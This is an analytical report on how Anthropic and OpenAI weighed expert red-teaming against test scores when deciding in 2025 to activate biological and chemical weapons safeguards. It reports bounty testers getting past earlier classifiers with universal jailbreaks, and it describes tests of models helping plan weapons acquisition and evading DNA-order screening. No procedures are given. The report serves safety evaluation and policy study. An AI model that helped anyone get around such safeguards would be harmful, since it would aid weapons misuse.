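# How expert judgment was weighed against test results in decisions to activate biological and chemical safeguards for frontier AI models

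## The thresholds, the safeguards and who decides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing a new one, the companies that build them test it for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to help people make or use biological and chemical weapons. A model that can guide a student through a difficult laboratory procedure might also guide someone who wants to start an epidemic. When a developer concludes that a model may be able to provide serious help of this kind, it releases the model with stronger safeguards than it would otherwise use.

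That conclusion draws on expert red-teaming and scored tests. In red-teaming, specialists converse with a model as a misuser might and describe in words how much it could help. Scored tests produce numbers, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Developers often compare these with an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists achieve on the same test. Some tests score people instead of the model, such as uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model under controlled conditions. Uplift is the improvement a person gains from the model over other resources such as the internet.

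In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. In July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treated ChatGPT agent, a version that browses the web and runs code for its user, as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August. Neither company claimed to have found the dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" of the capability and had chosen caution. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer turns on stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability, without finding that it is present. The experts' role in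 these decisions depended partly on what the companies' own rules required.

### What activation changes

Anthropic's earlier models ran under a baseline called ASL-2, which relied mainly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds safeguards outside the model. The main ones are classifiers, separate language models that check what the user types and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable uses and generated artificial conversations of each sort. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards, and a bounty scheme pays outsiders who report ways around the defences.

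Anthropic and the specialists it consulted expected that an amateur trying to misuse a model would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The safeguards are therefore meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that defeat a model's protections across most questions in a field. They are not meant to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that of 339 testers who got past an earlier set of classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons, four got answers to all eight questions, taking about 50 hours each on average.

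The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Two people must now approve any access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to move such a large file unnoticed. These controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single Anthropic out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rulebook for these decisions, put sophisticated insiders out of scope when it took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the activation. According to Anthropic's version history, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

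OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent are broadly similar. The company trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biological content and passes what it finds to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for accounts that seek help with weapons. OpenAI bans those users and may inform the police in extreme cases. A High designation also requires a separate set of security practices to protect the model's weights, from tightly limited access to independent audits.

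The classifiers require extra computing for each exchange, an amount Anthropic called moderate, and security roles took up 5.2% of Anthropic's staff at activation. Legitimate biologists bear the greatest burden, because the systems sometimes block them by mistake. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged was safe, and the monitor still missed about one dangerous case in six. (The error rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different.) Both companies planned exemptions for scientists they had vetted. Reducing false alarms can also weaken protection. Anthropic's production classifiers were smaller than the ones its testers had attacked and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust as a result. It also interpreted its own standard as not requiring measures whose costs were out of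 proportion to their benefits.

### The two thresholds as written

The 2025 threshold for ASL-3 is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", for example an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix to the same policy uses the wording "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which is a lower bar if the "or" is taken literally. The appendix also calls for comparing what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attacker is assumed to have funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise at the start.

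OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's assistance with the tools available in 2021. The category excludes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical threats too, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe.

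Both thresholds concern whether someone who could not have made a weapon before can now make one with a model's help. No test measures this directly, because novices would have to attempt to make a real weapon, some with the model and some without, and no one can run such an experiment. Even an uplift trial has to stop well short of a weapon. Developers therefore test parts of the problem, such as whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory protocol or give practical advice that is seldom published. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies". Someone still has to judge what a good score on a proxy implies about what an undergraduate could do with a year to work on it, so this is one point where expert opinion affects the decision, whether or not a policy requires it.

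The wording of the thresholds leaves much to judgment. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Anthropic's "significantly". Anthropic conceded in footnotes that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 is "hard to make in practice". It would be difficult, for example, to limit a control group in 2025 to the internet as it was in 2023. Anthropic keeps a list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, but treats it as sensitive, so outsiders cannot check a decision against it.

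### Ruling out, ruling in and the burden of proof

A rule-out evaluation is a test on which a low enough score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It works when the test covers something an attacker would need. For example, a model that cannot spot gross errors in a published protocol will not guide a beginner through a harder one. A high score proves much less, because the beginner may face other obstacles that the test does not cover. A rule-in evaluation is a harder test on which a high enough score shows that the model has the capability.

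There is a wide gap between rule-out and rule-in tests. A model can score too high on a rule-out test to be cleared, but too low on a rule-in test to confirm that it has crossed the threshold. This gap gets harder to avoid as models improve, because their scores on the easier tests approach the maximum. Those tests are then saturated, meaning they can no longer be used to distinguish between models or mark a threshold. Anthropic found that for models in this gap, "it takes longer to determine their status".

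What a developer does in the gap depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the case for safety. To keep a model under ASL-2, the company had to do four things:

- map the likely routes to harm;
- produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that determined users could not draw those skills out of it, using versions without the safety training that could hide them (a helpful-only model is one without its trained refusals);
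- forecast informally how far results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, the rule required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which models would be "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

Under Anthropic's rule, a specialist who reports that a model did something new and worrying therefore need not prove that it can help a novice build a weapon. The report only has to leave the case for safety unconvincing, and one high test score can do the same. Reassurance from experts must meet a much harder standard, because it has to help support the whole case.

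OpenAI's framework has no matching clause, so an unresolved case does not automatically receive a High designation. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI did commit to treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. The framework therefore allowed precaution without requiring it, and OpenAI chose precaution in the ChatGPT agent decision.

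Activating safeguards on doubt is also easier at some thresholds than at others. In May 2025 Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready, but it had not yet specified the safeguards for the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. If a model had reached OpenAI's next level, Critical, the company would have had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that readily acts on doubt at the lower threshold therefore has strong reasons to want more certainty at the higher one. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and that year used new thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

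### Who signs off

Anthropic compiled the evidence in a Capability Report, where it had to argue that the threshold was still "sufficiently far away". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made "the ultimate determination". If they decided to deploy, they had to share the decision and the feedback with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before going ahead. The policy gave neither body a vote on the individual model. The two officers also approved the report on whether the safeguards were good enough.

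At OpenAI, the automated test results go first to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". A committee of the Board can review a decision, and the Board can reverse it, which is a stronger check than Anthropic's policy provided.

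Neither policy contains a weight or formula for combining expert opinion with test scores. Anthropic promised to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" while developing and conducting its assessments. It "may also" do so before a final decision, and "will likely" seek feedback before deciding high-stakes matters. The two officers did not have to follow the advice or explain why they had not. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests fixed in advance. Anthropic dropped that approach in October 2024 because, it said, such tests could miss new risks or prove too strict, and the best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand. The change left more to the judgment of both experts and executives.

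OpenAI came closer to ranking the evidence. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High. Expert red-teaming belongs to a second layer, called deep dives, whose stated purpose is to provide evidence "validating the scalable evaluations' findings". Read literally, this means the experts check what the tests have already found. But the final determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and if the advisory group asks for independent expert opinion, that opinion is "one part of the holistic evidence". This wording would allow the experts' views to count for almost everything or almost nothing.

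### Four roles for expert opinion

The rules do not set how much weight expert opinion gets, so it has to be worked out from each decision. Expert opinion was decisive if the remaining evidence would have led to a different decision under the developer's own rule. It was corroborating if the experts agreed with the decision and the remaining evidence would have led to it anyway. Which of these applies depends heavily on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a single test that failed to rule the capability out could be enough for activation, and expert alarm, however strong, would then be corroborating. The same alarm would be decisive if every test had been reassuring. In some cases neither the scores nor the experts would have sufficed alone, so both were decisive.

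Expert opinion was overridden if the decision went against it. This is often hard to check, because red-teamers seldom vote on whether to activate safeguards. They report what a model did well and badly, and a single report can contain evidence both for and against activation.

Expert opinion was post hoc if the developer cited it for a decision already made, so the order of events matters more than how prominently the published account features the opinion. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model before it had determined whether that model needed them. Red-teamers' later reports on that model, Claude Opus 4, cannot have caused the initial decision, but they could have given Anthropic a reason not to reverse it.

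## The expert judgment inside the test scores

It is hard to tell whether expert opinion was decisive because most of the other evidence is test scores, which also depend partly on expert judgment. Specialists write the questions in most biological tests, take the tests themselves to provide a baseline, help choose the pass mark and often grade the answers. Red-teamers also exercise judgment, but only after seeing the model.

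### Questions

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed, shows how much a test can depend on the experts who write it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, introducing an error and describing the result. The experts checked one another's work, and OpenAI cut the set from more than 100 procedures to 52.

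The questions concentrate on tacit knowledge, the physical details that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. The test therefore reflects a belief, not shared by all specialists, that not knowing these details holds beginners back. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the experts the company surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suspected that its role as a barrier was overstated. If those skeptics are right, a model could do badly on a test of tacit knowledge and still help a beginner a great deal.

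### Baselines

Specialists can score low on tests in their own field. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, asks about problems in virology experiments. In the version Anthropic used, test-takers get credit for a question only if they mark every correct statement and no incorrect one, and specialists average 22.1%. Anthropic took that average as the pass mark, but considered the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it. OpenAI used an earlier version of the questions and asked for a single answer to each, which gave a human average of 40%. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai said that the older model GPT-4o matched the median virologist even within that virologist's narrow specialty.

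OpenAI's protocol test shows how much a developer's choice of summary can change the expert score. OpenAI adapted 108 questions from a public set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each one puts a gross error into a published protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score was 54%.

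In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported that only one version of its models, a helpful-only o3 with web access, had beaten the expert median. It scored 43%, one point above the median and 11 below the expert consensus, so whether it outperformed experts depends on which baseline is used. The one-point lead amounts to about one of the test's 108 questions. o3's score dropped when OpenAI removed more of the answers that models might have found online, and by July every model was below both baselines.

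The median is the score of the middle person in the group. Wallace and colleagues, for a different test, define the consensus as the score of the answer that experts chose most often. Pooling answers usually raises the score, because people who know the answer agree while people who guess make different mistakes. If five people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. The advantage can be much larger with more people and more wrong options. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported a median of 57% and a consensus of 80% in its system card for o1, an earlier model. It later replaced the median with the score of the 80th-percentile expert, which was 63%.

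| Test | Expert line | Score | Models compared with the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all correct options required | Average | 22.1% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and both Claude 4 models above | Anthropic |
| Virology, one option required | Average | 40% | All above, including GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| Protocol errors | Median | 42% | One version of o3 above in April 2025, none in July | OpenAI |
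| Protocol errors | Consensus | 54% | None above | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge | Median | 57% | All models in the o1 card above | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile | 63% | All models in the July 2025 card above | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge | Consensus | 80% | None above | OpenAI |

A model scoring 70% on the tacit knowledge test would thus do better than four out of five individual experts and worse than the experts as a group. The comparison with individuals seems more relevant to the thresholds, because a novice without a model does not have a panel of 19 scientists to consult, and even one competent adviser would be a large gain. OpenAI reports both kinds of baseline for the protocol test in its cards but does not say which mattered more for the designation.

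The 54% on the protocol test is also labeled inconsistently. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert. In a group of 19, that is roughly the fourth-best individual's score rather than a consensus score, though the two could coincide. Short written replies also rarely match word for word, so it is unclear how to identify the most common answer.

Small groups make all these lines uncertain. Twelve experts supplied the baseline for TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile of their scores depends heavily on the best two or three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that experts who lack time, tools or motivation will set the baseline too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

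*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological tasks that require programming, shows the practical difficulties. Its developers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They allowed up to five hours for each task and paid $200 for each one finished, which rewards finishing more than getting the answer right. They also had to make sure that the experts were not using AI, so they collected screenshots and compared the submissions with answers from models.

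Expert baselines may not remain useful for long. Cai reports that models have exceeded experts on many biological tests in the past two years, and SecureBio is now considering tests beyond human expert level. Specialists' scores could not serve as a baseline for such a test, and specialists might struggle to grade it.

### Grading

Anthropic's bioweapons knowledge test depends on expert judgment at nearly every stage. Staff with biosecurity experience at Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote its 33 questions. In summer 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic set the pass mark at 27 of 33, so a model had to match or exceed the experts on more than 80% of the questions.

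Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 17 on the test of biological weapons knowledge, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic put little trust in the result because it considered the test to have "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

Even perfect grading would leave some noise in such a short test. If the questions are independent, a score of 17 out of 33 has a standard error of almost three questions, so a drop of one question is uninformative. The ten-question gap to the pass mark is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A consistent bias could matter more, for example if the graders judged models more strictly than they judged people.

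Anthropic did not report how many graders it used, whether they knew which answers came from a model, or how often they agreed. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish all three. To measure agreement, they suggest a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that two graders would produce by chance. With that number, readers could judge whether Anthropic's doubts applied only to the comparison between models or also to the conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was far below the pass mark. I expect they applied only to the comparison, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

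OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, to write long-form questions and rubrics covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Another model, o1-preview, graded the answers. OpenAI then compared the model's grades with those of "a trusted biosecurity expert" and revised the rubric and the grader based on that expert's feedback. In an earlier exercise for o1, OpenAI had collected thousands of comparisons from 46 biology experts, who judged the models' answers against answers drawn from the three best by human experts.

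An automatic grader can apply one rubric to every answer far more consistently than a changing group of people can, but it extends one specialist's opinions to every score. If that specialist gave vague answers too much credit, the grader may do the same, and running the test again will not reveal the problem. OpenAI gave no figure for how closely the grader and the expert agreed. In the model report that McCaslin and colleagues offer as an example, three experts regrade a random tenth of the answers. McCaslin and colleagues also point to evidence that automatic graders favour models from their own family. Because an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI models, such a bias would have made them look more dangerous, which is a safer error than making them look less dangerous.

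### Pass marks

Even with a human baseline, developers must judge where to set the pass mark, because the written thresholds don't establish which rule is correct. Anthropic used the average specialist for the virology test, while OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert for TroubleshootingBench. Anthropic also required a model to reach the human level on all four sets of questions it used from LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's public benchmark. Claude Opus 4 reached it on three and was well below it on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures, so it would have passed under a rule requiring three out of four.

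Anthropic and Faculty, an AI company, developed six computational biology tasks to test whether models could carry out long analyses with specialised software. Outside specialists who worked with Anthropic helped set a lower and an upper bound for scores on each task. All the Claude models tested scored clearly below the lower bound on four tasks, but half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded that bound on one of the other two.

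Specialists at Faculty and staff at Anthropic also read the models' work. Anthropic found that models sometimes got high scores by looking up published results or recalling them from training. It gave those scores less weight because it wanted to measure help with novel pathogens. This seems reasonable, since a model that finds a known answer has not shown it can produce a new one. But it means the assessment depended on expert judgment both to set the bounds and to interpret the scores that exceeded them.

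The expert benchmark for SecureBio's creative biology test had even less evidence behind it. The test asks about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a weak proxy for designing new weapons. A human baseline was still in development when Anthropic used the test, and SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41% and Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%. If the estimate was roughly right, both models scored far higher than experts would have.

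Anthropic did not treat this as alarming, because nobody knew what score would indicate an ability to help with weapons. It asked only whether Claude Opus 4 was much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and took the similar scores as weak reassurance. It acknowledged that such comparisons can hide a gradual approach to a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues call this "ratcheting", and suggest that developers without a human baseline could ask a panel of experts to agree, over several rounds, on levels of concern. The result would still be opinion, but readers could see how many experts held it and how they reached it.

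The choice of statistic matters for models as much as for experts. When Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each creative biology question, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 45% to 81%. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was correct. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the maximum can deserve more weight, since one dangerous answer may be enough. Anthropic's argument is stronger for this test because the answers are hard to verify, but it would not hold where an attacker could easily check the result.

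Anthropic relied on a probabilistic model to get from test scores to the likelihood of an attack, and said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world. Such estimates need a baseline for how likely an attacker would be to succeed without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the numbers used for biological attacks as "structured expert priors", because there are no outcomes to check them against. Expert panels are small, and companies have no standard method for consulting them.

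### Testimony without a pass mark

Anthropic set no fixed threshold for red-teaming and instead asked Deloitte's specialists to report whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. That is much closer to the question Anthropic had to answer than anything a scored test measures. A red-teamer can also follow up on an unexpected answer, notice a danger that test designers did not foresee, and consider whether a mistake would stop an attacker or only delay them.

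Such reports are hard to compare because they have no common scale. One specialist may call an improvement substantial where another would call it modest. Red-teamers also choose different scenarios, so a new model can seem more dangerous only because its testers asked better questions. Comparisons are more reliable when the same team tests several models, as Deloitte did with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI asked seven experts to rate ChatGPT agent on a numerical scale, but a rating of 8 out of 10 can still mean different things to different experts.

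Scores make comparison easier, and much of the judgment in them predates the model. The 19 scientists who took OpenAI's protocol test did so before o3's release, so worries about ChatGPT agent could not have affected their answers. But a figure such as 17 out of 33 looks like a measurement even when it depends on how a few people interpreted a rubric. The developer can also exercise judgment after seeing the results, unless it has already committed to a pass mark and a statistic. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state whether the developer set its thresholds before or after running the test.

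Agreement between tests and expert testimony is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few organisations supply both. Deloitte wrote Anthropic's 33 questions, graded its uplift trial and red-teamed its models. SecureBio supplied tests to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and also examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. If specialists at one of these organisations are wrong about which steps a beginner finds hardest, their tests and their red-teaming may share the error. Ignoring the red-teamers' reports to see whether a decision would have been the same therefore removes only part of the experts' influence.

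## How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

### The advance commitment

The evidence was already mixed for Claude Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released under ASL-2 in early 2025. The model scored 69.7% on a test of long virology tasks. Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 capabilities for scores below 50% and considered them present for scores above 80%. In a written exercise on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used the model scored about 2.1 times as high as people who had only the internet, but every plan made with the model contained errors that would have caused it to fail.

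Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that some of the specialists who questioned the model thought it made too many critical errors for anyone to complete the whole process with its help, while others pointed to notable gains in its knowledge of particular steps. Anthropic concluded from Deloitte's red-teaming that the model did not warrant ASL-3. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs the tests and writes a report, which its Alignment Stress Testing team then criticises. The first results were hard to interpret, so this review took more work than usual, with several rounds between the two teams. Anthropic then cleared the model, but saw "a substantial probability" that the next one would need ASL-3.

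After that release, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted to have the protections ready before its policy required them and to start early on improving them through use. It did not mention expert opinion in giving these reasons. Experts may still have had some influence, since their reports on Claude Sonnet 3.7 were part of the evidence behind the forecast, but those reports were more reassuring than the later ones on Opus 4.

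The date of this commitment is unclear. In its activation report, Anthropic placed it after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in its public announcement, "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4". Both can be true. Anthropic was testing versions of Opus 4 throughout training, so the people who made the commitment may have seen early results. Anthropic has said only that the commitment came before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

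Anthropic also described the activation both as a step its policy allowed and as one the policy would require. In its announcement, it wrote that the policy lets it "err on the side of caution" and repeated the rule that doubt requires the higher standard. Both descriptions fit, because the protections were voluntary when Anthropic committed to them and became mandatory under its own rule once it had tested Opus 4 and could not rule the capability out.

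### The lines and the scores

Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions from different points in training) of Claude Opus 4 and of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it. Some of the snapshots were helpful-only. Different snapshots were strong in different fields, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. This was cautious because the decision-makers could see a worrying score from one snapshot even if the final model scored lower. The published figures mostly describe the final models. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive, so the table shows only part of what the decision-makers saw.

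| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less; significant extra risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology Task 1 | Rule out below 0.5; rule in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology Task 2 | Rule out below 0.5; rule in above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average specialist, 22.1% | Above | Above |
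| Weapons knowledge | 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four sets | Reached on three | Close on three |
| DNA screening | For at least one pathogen, a working design that passes several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

The DNA test measures whether a model can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic reported it with the other tests but did not include it in its lists of ASL-3 and ASL-4 evaluations.

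The two models fell on different sides of a threshold in only one of the seven scored results, Virology Task 1. Both were within the acceptable range in the uplift trial, both beat the average specialist in virology, and both fell short on weapons knowledge, LAB-Bench and DNA screening. Yet Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and not for the other model. It must therefore have considered how close each score was to its threshold, or evidence that had no threshold, such as the red-teamers' reports.

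Some of the thresholds had also changed since the previous model. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had set the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at consistent expert-level performance in every subfield, which is much harder to reach than the average specialist's score. It had also said that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3, but it used the benchmark again for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic first reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on 17 of the weapons knowledge questions and later gave the figure as 18, which is consistent with its doubts about the human grading.

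### The uplift trial

The uplift trial addressed Anthropic's threshold most directly, because it measured what people could do with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. They could use Claude's extended reasoning, its research tool and any other software, but got no hints on how to use them. The participants came from two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte's specialists graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

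The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with an error of plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported the ratio of the two as 2.53. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, although Anthropic later wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control group.

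The trial's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, so the risk was acceptable under the threshold as written. But Anthropic said the result was too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3, though it had not specified in advance how close would be too close. The policy did call for models to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold, and with groups this small, a gap of 0.27 is well within the range of chance.

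Anthropic published no error range for the ratio and did not say what its plus-or-minus figures represent. The ranges below are this report's own calculations from the published averages. They use a standard approximation, in which the relative error of a ratio of two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors.

If 13 points is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, then the standard error of each average is 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 points. That is 7% of 63 and 17% of 25, which combine to a standard error of about 19% for the ratio, or about 0.47. This gives a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 3.4.

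If the 13 points already mark a 95% interval around each average, the ratio ranges from roughly 1.1 to 3.9. The relative errors are 21% and 52%, which combine to about 56% of the ratio, or 1.4.

| Meaning of the plus or minus figure | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.6 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

Both ranges for Opus 4 include the 2.8 threshold, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below it. Both ranges for Sonnet 4 end below 2.8. However, the approximation treats the error in a ratio as symmetrical, which is not quite right. Calculating the ranges on a logarithmic scale shifts all four upward, and the wider one for Sonnet 4 then ends at about 3.0, slightly above the threshold.

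About 86% of the uncertainty in the Opus 4 ratio (measured as variance) comes from the control group. Its average is small, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot. If the people without Claude had averaged 22%, the Claude group's 63% average would have given a ratio of nearly 2.9. If 13 points is the standard deviation, reliably distinguishing a ratio of 2.53 from 2.8 would take about 100 people per group.

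The trial was much more informative about whether Opus 4 helped at all. The difference between 63% and 25% is too large to attribute to chance under either interpretation. The difference between Opus 4's 63% and Sonnet 4's 42% is also too large, although Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released.

The upper line, which marks significant extra risk, may be impossible to reach. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an examination of the trial by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out soon after the launch that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not give the range of the scale, but if the maximum is 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4 and no model can reach the line.

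The system card for the previous model suggests that the problem arose when Anthropic took both ratios from its design for a "real-world" uplift trial and set similar thresholds for written plans. In a real-world trial, the control group might almost never succeed, so success could easily become five times as common. Anthropic considered similar thresholds conservative for written plans, because a good plan does not give anyone materials, practical skill or persistence. But the plans were graded on a scale with a maximum score, which limits how high the ratio can go, so in this respect the choice was not conservative.

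For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also set a simpler threshold in advance, an average score of 80% in the group with the model. A model could at least reach that threshold, but Opus 4's 63% would have fallen short.

Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggested that it might be the improvement divided by the score of the group with the model. That definition matches the ratio, since a fivefold increase gives (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8. Opus 4's result would then be 38/63, or about 0.6. If raw uplift were the plain difference in scores, the group with the model would again have to score more than 100%, since the control group scored 25%.

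If scores stop at 100%, the trial could not show that a model had the capability, and the most alarming conclusion it allowed was "unable to rule out." Anthropic says rule-in evaluations typically involve uplift trials, so this limit may help explain why it never reached a firmer finding on Opus 4.

Deloitte's rubric, which specialists used to grade the plans, also made a large difference. Anthropic first reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell to 1.53 under an updated rubric. That drop of about 0.57 was roughly twice the distance between Opus 4's ratio and the acceptable limit, which stayed at 2.8. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the result would have been about 3.5, well over the limit. The proportion might have been different for Opus 4, however, and the new rubric may be better.

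### The virology tasks

Models attempted the long-form virology tasks on their own. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, another outside company. Each task concerns a different pathogen and requires a model to design the overall workflow and write laboratory protocols. To succeed, the model must complete every subtask accurately. Unlike a set of separate questions, the tasks therefore test whether a model can get through a long process in which one mistake may ruin the result.

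Opus 4 scored 0.83 on Task 1 and 0.72 on Task 2. Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, a score below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, a score above 0.8 rules it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. On a literal reading, Opus 4 crossed the rule-in threshold on Task 1 only. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its "level of concern", and did not say whether a model had to exceed 0.8 on both tasks.

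The 0.83 warrants caution because it is the best of five attempts, the kind of maximum that Anthropic discounted on the creative biology test. It is also only 0.03 above the cutoff, and Anthropic gave no error range for it in the text. The gains over earlier models came mainly from designing biological sequences, so they may be weaker evidence that the model could guide a beginner in the lab. Still, Anthropic chose both the statistic and the cutoff, and it would have been hard to argue under its policy that a model with this score was sufficiently far from the threshold.

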